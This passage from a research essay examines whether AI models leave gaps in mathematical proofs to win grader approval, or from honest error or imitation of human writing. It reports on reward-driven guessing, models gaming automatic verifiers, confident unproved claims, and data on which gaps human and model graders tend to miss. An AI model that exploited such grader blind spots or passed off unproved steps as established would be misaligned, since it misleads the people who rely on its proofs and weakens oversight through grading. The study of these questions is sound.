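This argument assumes that the grader reads the proof. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a gap that leaves the answer intact has a detection rate of zero wherever it falls, so the formula leaves the share of gaps in each part of the proof unchanged. Such training does not reward hiding gaps, so we should expect careless gaps throughout the proof, including in the core step and where they are easy to see.

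In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find the length of the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted m = 519. It did not try to show that no tour is longer, which was the core step.

Ding and colleagues measured how often such flaws earn full reward. In three models, 20–40% of the solutions with right answers had an invalid step, as judged by another model. When the team trained a model on final answers, its accuracy improved, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%. We would expect this from the formula, since sound and flawed solutions with the right answer earn the same reward. Ding and colleagues, however, argue that equal rewards cause models to "internalize these unreliable reasoning patterns".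 The constant 30% shows that training failed to remove the flaws, but it does not show that training made them more common among the model's right answers.

Final-answer rewards may also explain why models so rarely admit failure. Ren and colleagues conjecture that under such rewards "guess-and-verify strictly dominates giving up". In Ding and colleagues' setup, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, so a guess can never score lower than giving up. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns −0.9 on average, while giving up always earns −1.

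Some of Ren and colleagues' other results fit the conjecture, although they did not test it by training models with different rewards. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at contest level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They then told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of problems with a correct, properly derived answer fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Evidently, the models had used most of the shortcuts in place of derivations they couldn't produce.

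Newer models in two of three families took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus improved for three versions and then got worse. The falling rates seem to count against the idea that training causes shortcuts, although the measured rates would also fall if the model judge missed more of them.

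*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked how confident a model was in its next words during training on final answers. By the end, the model was more confident at the critical points of its wrong solutions than at those of its right ones. This may help explain why flawed proofs sound so confident, but the wrong solutions had earned no reward, so the grader's approval can't be the direct cause.

Much of the 2025 evidence looks more like carelessness than concealment. On the USAMO, o3-mini called essential steps "trivial", but an essential step is one of the places an olympiad judge is most likely to check. Petrov and colleagues remark that extending a pattern from small cases can work well when a problem asks only for a number, and models did the same in proofs. Lemmata's blog post *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* suggests more simply that AI systems may be bad at proofs because "they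 haven't really been trained on proofs".

### What mathematicians have noticed

In a June 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*), the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI-generated proofs "can look superficially flawless". He attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, which had trained models to produce text that "looks like what is correct". He added that the errors are often subtle but, once found, turn out to be "really stupid" ones that no human would make.

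Stupid errors count against the theory that gaps fall where the mathematics is hard, but Tao was describing how proofs look and did not measure where they break. In the same interview, he said that companies couldn't hire enough people to grade proofs for billions of training runs. If so, the pressure to look correct in 2025 must have come from something other than people grading proofs, possibly the older practice of training chatbots on people's preferences between answers, since a reader may well prefer the more polished one.

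Graders have long used polish as a clue to quality. Tao told Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too and would "emphasize the wrong things", but that "AI has broken that signal". Model graders may also respond to presentation. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO solutions, it gave QwQ 23.8 points out of 42, while the human judges gave it 1.2. The researchers suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the model to follow.

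*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports the same kind of behaviour outside proofs: models trained on automatically checked reasoning tasks can satisfy the checker while avoiding the reasoning it was meant to test.

### What the view predicts

The approval view predicts that, among steps of equal difficulty, a model trained on graded proofs will leave more of its gaps where its grader is less likely to notice them. This pattern should be stronger after training than before, and weak or absent in a model trained only on final answers. If developers trained the same model with a grader that missed gaps in different steps, the model's gaps should shift to those steps.

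The view would be weaker if gaps depended on how difficult a step is and not on how often graders detect gaps there, or if graded training reduced gaps by the same proportion everywhere. A cluster of gaps in accepted proofs would not be enough to show a trained habit, because graders reject proofs when they catch the gaps, so the gaps left in accepted proofs would cluster where graders miss them anyway. Researchers would have to examine all of a model's drafts, including those the grader rejected. The cluster would appear in the full set of drafts if the model had learned a habit, but not if selection were the only cause.

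A model that writes for its grader should also shift its gaps, without further training, when it is told that a different grader will read its proof. If the gaps came from a fixed habit, they would stay where they were.

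## Two rival explanations: steps the model cannot prove, and habits copied from human proofs

According to the honest-error explanation, a model leaves a gap at a step because it cannot prove that step, which on a hard problem is usually the core one. According to the imitation explanation, models leave gaps because they learned to write proofs from human authors, who regularly leave out steps and often write "clearly" when they do. Neither explanation assumes anything about graders, and either process can produce a gap that looks deliberately hidden.

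### Stuck at the core step

Mahdavi and colleagues reproduce a model's attempt at an IMO Shortlist problem about a polynomial P in three variables. The value of P stays the same if we replace z with xy − z, y with zx − y, or x with yz − x. The task is to prove that P depends only on the combination t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model checked that t is also unchanged by each substitution, expanding the brackets each time. It then declared that P must depend only on t because P is unchanged by the same substitutions. That follows only if every polynomial unchanged by them depends only on t, which is what the problem asks the model to prove.

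The model may have written a page of correct algebra before the one sentence that matters because it could do the algebra. A suspicious reader could take this for concealment, but honest error is the simpler explanation.

Sometimes the gap is a step that the proof leaves out entirely. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts mathematicians' reports on AI systems' failures in the first round of First Proof. One question concerned smoothing a surface built from flat pieces. The model correctly showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, but it never checked that these local smoothings fit together where they overlap. Mohammed Abouzaid, who posed the question, called this kind of gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete. But a model that didn't recognise the need for the check would write the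 same proof.

Gaps in core steps are, if anything, evidence against concealment, because those steps usually carry the most points. A model that had learned where graders look should be most thorough in the core step, but the polynomial proof is more thorough elsewhere.

The argument from points is stronger for problems that the model could have solved with more effort than for problems beyond its ability. A writer who can't prove the core step can't move the gap to a routine one, and can only choose how to word the gap and what to put around it. On problems the model can't solve, training for approval could therefore change how a gap looks but could hardly change where in the mathematics it falls.

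### Why the gap goes unmarked

An honest writer who can't prove a step would probably say so. The models in the Open Proof Corpus had explicit permission to admit this, but they seldom did.

One reply is that the model may not detect its own errors. Another of Mahdavi and colleagues' examples involves n blocks, each weighing at least 1, with a total weight of 2n. For any target r from 0 to 2n − 2, the solver must find a set of blocks that weighs between r and r + 2. This amounts to showing that the possible weights, listed in order, never jump by more than 2. The model wrote that neighbouring weights in the list differ by at least 1, which is false (two of the blocks might weigh 1 and 1.5). It then used this claim as though it meant that they differ by at most 1. That reversal supplies what the problem asks for. But a reader can find it by comparing two adjacent lines, so it would be an odd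 place for a model to try to hide a gap.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found a more general version of this. They had models write proofs in a bare logical notation that a program can check line by line. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own, and even the best models did this. A model can therefore write a step that it is able to recognise as wrong. This supports the reply, but it weakens the simplest form of honest error, in which gaps occur where a model lacks the ability to do better, because some gaps evidently occur where the model fails to check its steps while writing.

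A second reply is that models have never properly learned to flag a gap. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on general questions, not proofs, and found that they hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was therefore some indication of error, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions left out what they were referring to, so any answer required an assumption. Of 471 attempts to answer these questions, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Leaving an assumption unstated in a proof is a similar omission, and the models did this here even though no proof grader was involved.

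The Open Proof Corpus supports the same conclusion, since nearly all the admissions of failure in it came from one model, o3. If difficulty alone determined whether a model admitted failure, the other models should have done so too. Differences in training are the more likely cause, though these could lie in what the developers taught or in what they happened to reward.

Neither reply explains Gemini's answer to the puzzle about the queue, in which it wrote that its approach had failed and then cited an irrelevant olympiad problem. However, human authors also often cite something at the same point in a proof.

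### What human authors leave out on purpose

Philosophers of mathematical practice have studied the gaps that authors leave deliberately. Much of this work starts from a 2003 article by Don Fallis, who distinguished three kinds of gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives his definitions, which in plainer words are:

- an inferential gap, where the argument that the author has in mind is not a proof
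- an enthymematic gap, where the author has an argument in mind but doesn't state all of it
- an untraversed gap, where the author hasn't tried to check directly that every step follows from earlier ones by a basic inference, meaning one that mathematicians accept without further argument

Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, describes these as failures of evaluation, communication and performance respectively. For the enthymematic kind, he also requires that the author know the missing steps and have verified them, and that readers be able to reconstruct them easily from what they all know.

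Suppose three people write the same sentence: "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is clearly divisible by 6". The first knows that the product contains an even number and a multiple of 3, but leaves this out to save space (an enthymematic gap). The second thinks that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 6, which is false for 1, 2 and 3 (an inferential gap). The third has often seen "clearly" after products like this one and has never asked why (an untraversed gap).

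Only the first writer can properly say "clearly". A model that copies the word but cannot supply the step is like the third writer, and its gap is untraversed but looks enthymematic. Honest error, by contrast, mostly produces inferential gaps, like the second writer's. These definitions depend on what the author has in mind, and a model's closest equivalent is the reasoning it produces before its answer. If the model worked out the steps in that reasoning and then wrote "easy to show" in their place, the gap really is enthymematic.

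Untraversed gaps are not always a fault. Fallis argued that some accepted proofs contain gaps that no mathematician has bridged, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work by Line Edslev Andersen in support. Computer checking has also found gaps in established results, including the four colour theorem, and the people checking were able to fill them. Experienced authors who skip a step are therefore often relying on a sound sense of what will work. A model that copies their style learns to skip steps too, but may lack the judgment to know which steps are safe to skip.

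It may also apply that permission in the wrong setting. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) discusses two standards for research proofs. A proof is transferable if a typical expert can be convinced of the theorem by the proof and prior knowledge alone. It is fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes without developing significant new mathematics, and some accepted proofs do need such fixing. By the second standard, a missing core step in an olympiad solution might not matter much, since an expert could supply it without new mathematics, but in a contest the contestant is expected to supply it.

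### Authors skip what readers skim

The case for imitation becomes a bigger problem for the approval view once we consider how mathematicians read. Andersen argues in *Reading Mathematical Proofs as Narratives* that they read a proof much as anyone reads a story. If we are told that a guest watched the host open his presents, ate some cake and left, we assume that the guest brought a present too, because we have a script for birthday parties. Mathematicians have scripts for how results of a given type usually go. In the interviews Andersen draws on, they said that they slow down when something surprises them, and the interviews suggest that they don't read the expected parts thoroughly.

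Human authors leave out the steps their readers expect and spell out the unusual ones, so the steps they omit tend to be ones readers would barely have checked. A model that learned only to copy human proofs, and was never graded, would therefore also leave gaps where readers seldom look, which is the pattern that is supposedly evidence of optimisation for approval.

A model can mislead readers by copying the outward signs of a familiar argument. Andersen cites an analysis of several hundred proofs, which found that authors often include cues to their method. Such cues could lead a reader to fill in a familiar argument where it doesn't apply. In one of the First Proof attempts that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the model used a genuine formula from number theory in a setting with an extra twist. It treated the twist, which was the point of the question, as harmless.

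Readers also take the author into account. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) examined how the supposed author affected nine mathematicians' evaluations of six arguments. Andersen notes that readers may check an unusual move more carefully if it comes from a doctoral student rather than an experienced mathematician. A model that writes like an experienced mathematician may therefore gain some trust it hasn't earned.

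Some of the human writing that models copy was itself shaped by the wish for approval. In *what is a proof* (2012), mathbabe complains that mathematicians want credit for proving things but don't always want to do the work, so they sometimes prove one result, claim a more general one and offer only a "sketch of a proof" for it. Greiffenhagen (2023), who interviewed 95 journal editors, found that peer review does not guarantee correctness and that experts can disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps.

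However, imitation alone does not easily explain gaps at core steps. Good authors explain a new idea at length, so a model that copied them faithfully should write most where the 2025 proofs had the least detail. Combining the two explanations helps. The model's inability to prove the core step would explain why the gap falls there, and imitation would explain why the gap reads like a routine omission.

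One First Proof question, for example, asked whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign zero probability to the same events. The answer is no. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash began by asserting that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, and added: "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The assertion is false in three dimensions, the case in question, and the answer depends on this point. The rest of the argument follows correctly from the assertion. Inability explains the missing mathematics, but the sentence covering the gap is one a specialist might have written about a true result.

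### Prompts that forbid skipping

The obvious objection to imitation is that the prompts told models not to skip steps, which ought to have overridden a copied habit.

Both people and models can keep habits of style despite instructions. For example, models needlessly boxed their answers on the USAMO, although they learned that habit from rewards and not from human prose. An instruction to write out every step helps only if the writer knows the steps.

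Ren and colleagues' experiment suggests that the habit of copying shortcuts from human proofs is not very hard to suppress, since most shortcuts disappeared once the instructions prohibited them and let models give up. Models took most of those shortcuts because they could not prove the steps, so imitation explains only how they wrote the shortcuts up when giving up was not an option.

Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test, since a copied habit should be there beforehand. *NaturalProver* (2022), which predates today's reasoning models, already had a category for invalid justifications in generated proofs. In its example, the model justifies a formula for the average of a squared random quantity by citing the power series for the exponential function. The citation looks like a justification but has nothing to do with the step. One example doesn't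 show how common such citations were, but it suggests that models could produce them without recent training methods.

Ding and colleagues found that the share of flaws stayed steady throughout training, which suggests that the flaws didn't originate in training. But the reward depended on the final answer, so the result can't show what happens when a grader reads the proof.

### Is "clearly" a warning sign?

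If models copy "clearly" without being able to supply the step, the word should be more common at gaps. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested a version of this on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof questions. Reading the proofs by hand, they found that each one depended on an unjustified claim. They then had a program search for phrases such as "clearly", "trivially", "well-known" and "standard argument", and asked a second model whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. This caught the gap in four of the eight proofs. The other four gaps had no such wording, because the model had applied a known result or formula where it didn't hold, without comment.

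Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that all five sentences confirmed by the second model were real gaps. But every proof in the sample was flawed, so the test can't show how often the same phrases appear in correct proofs. If half of all correct proofs also contain one, finding one in half of the flawed proofs doesn't help tell the two apart. The four misses are more useful, because they show that a search for telltale words can overlook many gaps, even in a weak model's proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that gaps without such words are more common still in stronger models, which can draw on more real theorems to misapply.

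Studies outside proof-writing mostly link errors to words of doubt. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found more hedging and words such as "alternatively" in incorrect responses. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined models' explanations of how they had classified classroom talk. It found that "might" and "I think" were more common when the model was wrong, and "because" and "therefore" when it was right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 2.1% of wrong answers were openly assertive. None of these studies isolated "clearly", and a polished proof may omit hesitations that appeared while the model was working. Still, the studies give little reason to expect errors to come mainly with emphatic wording.

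*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is more relevant, though it studies models that reason about images. The models' explanations contained more markers of certainty than of doubt. They also often left out steps, and people tended not to notice. Omissions without any marker may be the hardest to spot.

The judging instructions in *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of whether models will go along with false theorems, list steps marked as trivial or obvious without justification among the common faults. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) has an error category called "Vague Argument", which includes relying on the word "obvious". Training against graders like these should make words like "clearly" rarer, whether or not the model learns to prove the step. So when a model writes "clearly" in place of a core step, it looks more like a habit copied from human proofs than a successful way to hide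 the gap, at least where the grader has instructions to look for it.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the two rival explanations with optimisation for approval. "Private reasoning" means the text a model produces before its final proof. Selection and trained habit may leave no trace in this text, so finding no mention of graders there would count only against the most demanding version of the approval view, in which the model writes for its grader.

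| Evidence | Optimisation for approval | Honest error | Imitation | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core steps the model can't prove | Gap | Gap | Gap, under a stock phrase | No: all three agree on the location |
| Core steps the model can prove | Proved, because they carry the most points | Proved, apart from slips | Proved, because authors dwell on new ideas | No: all three agree |
| Routine steps | Gaps where graders seldom look | Few gaps | Gaps where authors usually skip | Partly: it tells honest error from the other two, which largely agree |
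| Wording | Fewer of the phrases that graders watch for, even where gaps remain | No particular wording | Stock phrases about as often as in human proofs, even without an argument behind them | Yes |
| Retraining with a different grader | Gaps move to steps that the new grader misses | Gaps may become fewer but don't follow the grader | Gaps stay where human authors skip | Partly: it tests approval, but the two rivals largely agree |
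| Private reasoning | A model writing for its grader notices the gap and covers it; otherwise no clear prediction | A failed attempt, or a wrong step that the model accepts | No attempt at the step | Partly: it can separate the rivals, but can't rule out a trained habit |

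## Which parts of a proof graders check, and which they miss

The location of gaps can show optimisation for grader approval only if graders miss some kinds of gap more often than others. They may be more likely to miss claims introduced with "it is easy to see", skipped cases and lemmas stated without proof, because they have to stop and think to notice that anything is missing. Nobody appears to have published how often graders catch each of these. The available evidence comes from grading schemes, which show where a proof can gain or lose points, and from comparisons between graders, which show how often flawed proofs are accepted.

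### What a grading scheme makes graders look for

Petrov and colleagues' grading scheme for Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO gives the most points to the step that makes it possible to bound the digits of nᵏ in base 2n. How it treats two much smaller steps is better evidence of what a grader is likely to check.

The usual proof finds the digit in position i, counting from 0 on the right, by dividing nᵏ by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ and taking the remainder. This remainder is a multiple of nⁱ⁺¹. Dividing it by (2n)ⁱ shows that the digit is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down, which exceeds any given d once n is large enough.

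That argument needs a limit on i, since n/2ⁱ shrinks as i grows. The limit takes one line to prove, because nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ and so has at most k digits. Petrov and colleagues still withhold the last point from anyone who doesn't prove the limit.

The argument also needs a nonzero remainder, which holds because n is odd. (For even n the result can fail; for example, 2⁴ is 100 in base 4.) This step is about as short as the other, but the scheme requires only a correct bound, usually obtained by showing divisibility. Zero is also a multiple of nⁱ⁺¹, so a careful grader would still look for the missing step, but one who was ticking off items might not. Graders can therefore catch gaps in two routine steps of similar length at quite different rates, depending on which steps the scheme lists.

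*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a marking scheme for Problem 2, which is about a polynomial whose divisors have zero coefficients. The proof relies on a lemma that two neighbouring coefficients can't both be zero if the roots are real, distinct and nonzero. Proving the lemma earns 2 points, and a flawed proof of it caps the score at 5 out of 7. Failing to justify an early simplification caps the score at 6. A solver who asserts the lemma without proving it but does everything else would therefore get 5 points, losing only 2 for a gap in a core step.

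Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote this scheme and the others in that study, under instructions to give at least 4 points to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality, but their most serious complaint about earlier drafts was that many gave partial credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it. A grader could follow such a scheme exactly and still reward an unproved lemma.

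Schemes also help less when a solution uses an unexpected approach. The experts noted that the drafts tended to divide the points among the steps of the official solution, while a human-written scheme for one of the same problems gave partial credit based on how strong a result the contestant had proved. A grader facing an unfamiliar argument has to work out which steps are core before deciding how many points to deduct for a gap. Official IMO markers confer partly for this reason, so that every contestant loses the same number of points for the same gap.

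### Where people look, and what they overlook

In a 2012 study, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians while they judged whether short arguments were valid proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests they were trying to work out unstated reasons why one line followed from another. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid.

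The study also concluded that mathematicians do not skim a proof before reading it closely. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos argued that they do, as many mathematicians report, and Inglis and Alcock defended their reading of the data. The dispute matters here because a reader who has skimmed a proof already has an idea of its structure, and may then read the details less critically where they seem to fit.

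If mathematicians spend effort on the links between neighbouring lines, they are likely to notice a gap covered only by the word "clearly". They might be more likely to overlook a missing case, because no particular line looks wrong. But eye movements don't show which errors readers catch, and the arguments in the study were far shorter than a typical olympiad solution.

The Open Proof Corpus gives a better idea of how much people miss. Most disagreements between its judges came from overlooked errors, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that clearer instructions could not have resolved those cases. Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs, so they probably missed many of the errors without feeling unsure.

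The judges' 90.4% agreement gives a rough estimate of how often they miss flaws. If every disagreement arose because one judge missed a flaw, judges miss flaws independently, and 57% of the double-graded proofs were flawed, as in the corpus overall, then the 9.6% disagreement rate implies that each judge passed about 9% of the flawed proofs. The true figure would be higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, because both judges would pass those proofs and so wouldn't disagree. This average also doesn't show whether judges missed mainly asserted lemmas, skipped cases or false steps.

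The corpus does provide direct evidence about one kind of wording. Under its guidelines, judges were to distrust an unjustified "trivial", so the word was a reason to look harder. Ma and colleagues used the prompt to give the models that wrote their proofs a similar warning, that if a step was not properly explained, "the judge will assume that you cannot explain it".

Graders agree less about how many points to deduct for a gap. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions. The experts gave the same score to 58% of them and came within one point of each other on 85%. Ma and colleagues' experts came within one point on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them graded. Some of this variation must come from overlooked errors, but two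 graders who see the same gap can also disagree about how serious it is.

### How many flawed proofs get past model graders

The first attempts to grade olympiad proofs with models went badly. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and o4-mini grade proofs for the 2025 USAMO, giving them the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct grading for each problem. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given them 0.9. Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. o4-mini's scores were closer to the human scores, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

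Newer graders are much better, though they still pass many flawed proofs. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level results. The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

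A judge's overall pass rate can hide this problem. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of the seven judges to the experts' 67.7%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. These mistakes partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

Presentation accounts for a little of the leniency. Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max tended to grade proofs more leniently when they contained more mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Its grading also hardly changed when Gonzalez and colleagues gave it a stricter scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Its correlation with the experts' scores was 0.69 under the original scheme and 0.67 under the stricter one. Naming a fault in the grading scheme may therefore not reliably get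 a model to check for it.

Kong and colleagues tested graders, including more recent models, on 888 proofs that experts had annotated from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The researchers had selected hard cases, on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so graders would presumably do better on a random sample.

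Ospanov and colleagues had 20 models grade the solutions with planted errors. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large differences in score count more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the grading scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

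On average the extra material helped, but it made some small models worse at grading. Qwen3-8B gave solutions about 1 point too many without a marking scheme and almost 3 points too many with one. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to small models' tendency to award most of the available points on each line of the scheme. Such a grader could give a high score to a proof that mentions every expected step, even if it proves none of them.

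Graders' errors also vary with which model wrote the proof. Ma and colleagues had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 grade proofs by all three models, and every grader was more generous to Gemini's proofs than to o3's. The gap was largest when Gemini graded its own proofs, which it overrated by an average of 1.4 points. Gemini's proofs were also weaker on average than o3's, and model graders tend to overrate weak proofs, so the result may not mean that Gemini's gaps fall in places that are harder to spot.

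### Seeing a gap and charging for it

A grader can pass a flawed proof because it missed the gap or because it judged the gap minor. Both errors have the same effect on training, but they need different fixes. Fixing the first requires better reading of the proof, and fixing the second requires better judgment about which steps are core.

Most published figures don't separate judges that miss a gap from those that find it but penalise it too little. In Gonzalez and colleagues' results, a judge that found a gap and gave the proof 0.9 when the experts gave it 0.75 counts as lenient, as does a judge that found nothing wrong. The same pattern of leniency appeared when the judges could only pass or fail a proof, so the scale didn't cause it, but that doesn't show what the judges had detected. From the comments, the researchers report that human graders penalised missing assumptions and broken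 chains of logic, while the models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure.

Ma and colleagues' study of their own grader, ProofGrader, separates the two more clearly. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a grading scheme, then takes the median score. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert score by 2 points or more.

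In one of them, DeepSeek-R1 reduced Problem 3 of the 2024 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad to a function f(s, t) that it claimed was never negative. Simple counterexamples show that the function can be negative, which invalidates the whole reduction. Ma and colleagues use this as an example of how ProofGrader treats a fatal error as missing justification and awards partial credit. In cases like this, the grader flags the right sentence but treats a false step as a true one that needs a fuller argument.

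In other cases, the grader seems to have missed the gap. On a problem from the 2023 contest, Gemini built an elaborate argument that assigned heights to paths, but it never checked that the paths do not cross, which the proof required. ProofGrader tended to reward such arguments for their overall structure and technical vocabulary without verifying the conditions that make them valid. Since no sentence in the proof looks suspicious, a grader can find the omission only by knowing what the method requires and checking whether the proof includes it.

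Kong and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which a grader rejects a bad proof for the wrong reason. They used another model, which agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, to compare each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it gave a matching explanation for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, then, there was no evidence that it had found the real flaw. Requiring a correct explanation lowered the share of invalid proofs rejected by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the models. If a grader like this supplied the reward, a writer could lose points for a harmless slip while the fatal gap went undetected.

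Reference solutions help graders with both problems. When o3 graded without a reference solution or marking scheme, it gave the weakest proofs (those that experts had scored from 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points more than when it had both. It called one proof of an inequality from the 2022 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, "essentially correct" and awarded 7 points without this material, but awarded 1 point with it after finding that a key inequality fails for some values. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

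o3 was most lenient on problems that it could not solve well itself, where it scored proofs 1.4 points higher without the extra material than with it. On problems that it could solve, it scored proofs 0.9 points lower without the material. Some gaps are therefore much less likely to be penalised than others, as the approval view requires, but those least likely to be penalised are on problems where a similar model would also make honest errors.

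### Are omissions safer than false statements?

The model grader ProofGrader was sometimes too harsh on proofs that left out trivial steps. This partly contradicts the intuition that an omission is easier to get away with than a false statement, which a grader can see and refute. On a problem from the 2023 USAMO, o3 had a valid approach using coordinates but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated all the angles and lines that depended on that point as unproved. Overall, ProofGrader's score was more than one point too low in 12.2% of cases and more than one point too high in 10.8%.

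QEDBench shows a similar contrast between subjects. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to human graders accepting unstated steps in standard calculations, while the models mark proofs down for omitting them. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. The explanation is plausible, but these figures are averages for whole subjects and don't isolate the effect of omitted steps.

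Models do miss some omissions, such as the unproved lemmas that Ren and colleagues' model judge tended to overlook. Graders seem more likely to miss a problem when they have to do more mathematics to see it. Finding a counterexample to a confidently stated lemma, or remembering that a theorem applies only to connected graphs, takes more work than noticing a missing line of algebra.

The method of Ospanov and colleagues could settle the question, because they know which errors they planted. Their list includes 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications, where the argument is correct as far as it goes but doesn't explain every condition or step. But their results compare total scores, which don't show how often a grader caught each kind of error. Even with those rates, there are so few incomplete justifications that a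 single detection would change their rate by 17 percentage points. They planted logical gaps most often because those are easy to control and to spot, so a grader might find them more easily than the gaps that models leave by themselves.

On present evidence, the approval view's list of places where graders would miss a gap needs revising. A gap in a step marked "trivial" is risky when the grader has been told to distrust the word, and some model graders penalise even harmless omissions. An unchecked condition in a respectable-looking method is probably less likely to be caught. The table shows what researchers know about each kind of gap. Only the last row gives a detection rate for people as well as for models.

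| Kind of gap | Human graders | Model graders | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core step called "clear" or "trivial" | Judges for the Open Proof Corpus had instructions to fail it | Some grading instructions list it as a fault | None for people or models |
| Routine step left out | Often acceptable, unless the scheme asks for it | Sometimes penalised too heavily | None for people or models |
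| Skipped case | Gonzalez and colleagues' experts took off at least half the marks when proofs wrongly assumed that a graph was finite | Little direct evidence | None for people or models |
| Lemma stated without proof | Usually loses points, but some draft schemes gave credit for the statement | Often overlooked, according to Ren and colleagues | None for lemmas alone; a vote of three models missed 39% of shortcuts of all kinds |
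| False claim in a polished argument | Experts caught the published examples, but nobody knows how many they missed | Ma and colleagues' grader sometimes treated it as a minor omission | None for people or models |
| Method used without checking its conditions | Experts caught the published examples, but nobody knows how many they missed | Ma and colleagues' grader sometimes rewarded the method anyway | None for people or models |
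| Any flaw serious enough to fail the proof | Each judge missed about 9%, by the rough estimate from the Open Proof Corpus | Missed 26–62% of Kong and colleagues' hard cases; in Gonzalez and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 Pro missed 38% and Llama 4 Maverick 75% | About 91% for people; 25–74% for these models, on different sets of proofs |

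## Whether gaps cluster more than difficulty predicts

To show that gaps cluster where graders seldom look, a researcher needs to know how often models leave gaps in each kind of step and how often they would if only difficulty mattered. Several studies have recorded where or how proofs go wrong, but some of their figures are less informative than they look, and none gives the second rate.

### How far into the proof the first error comes

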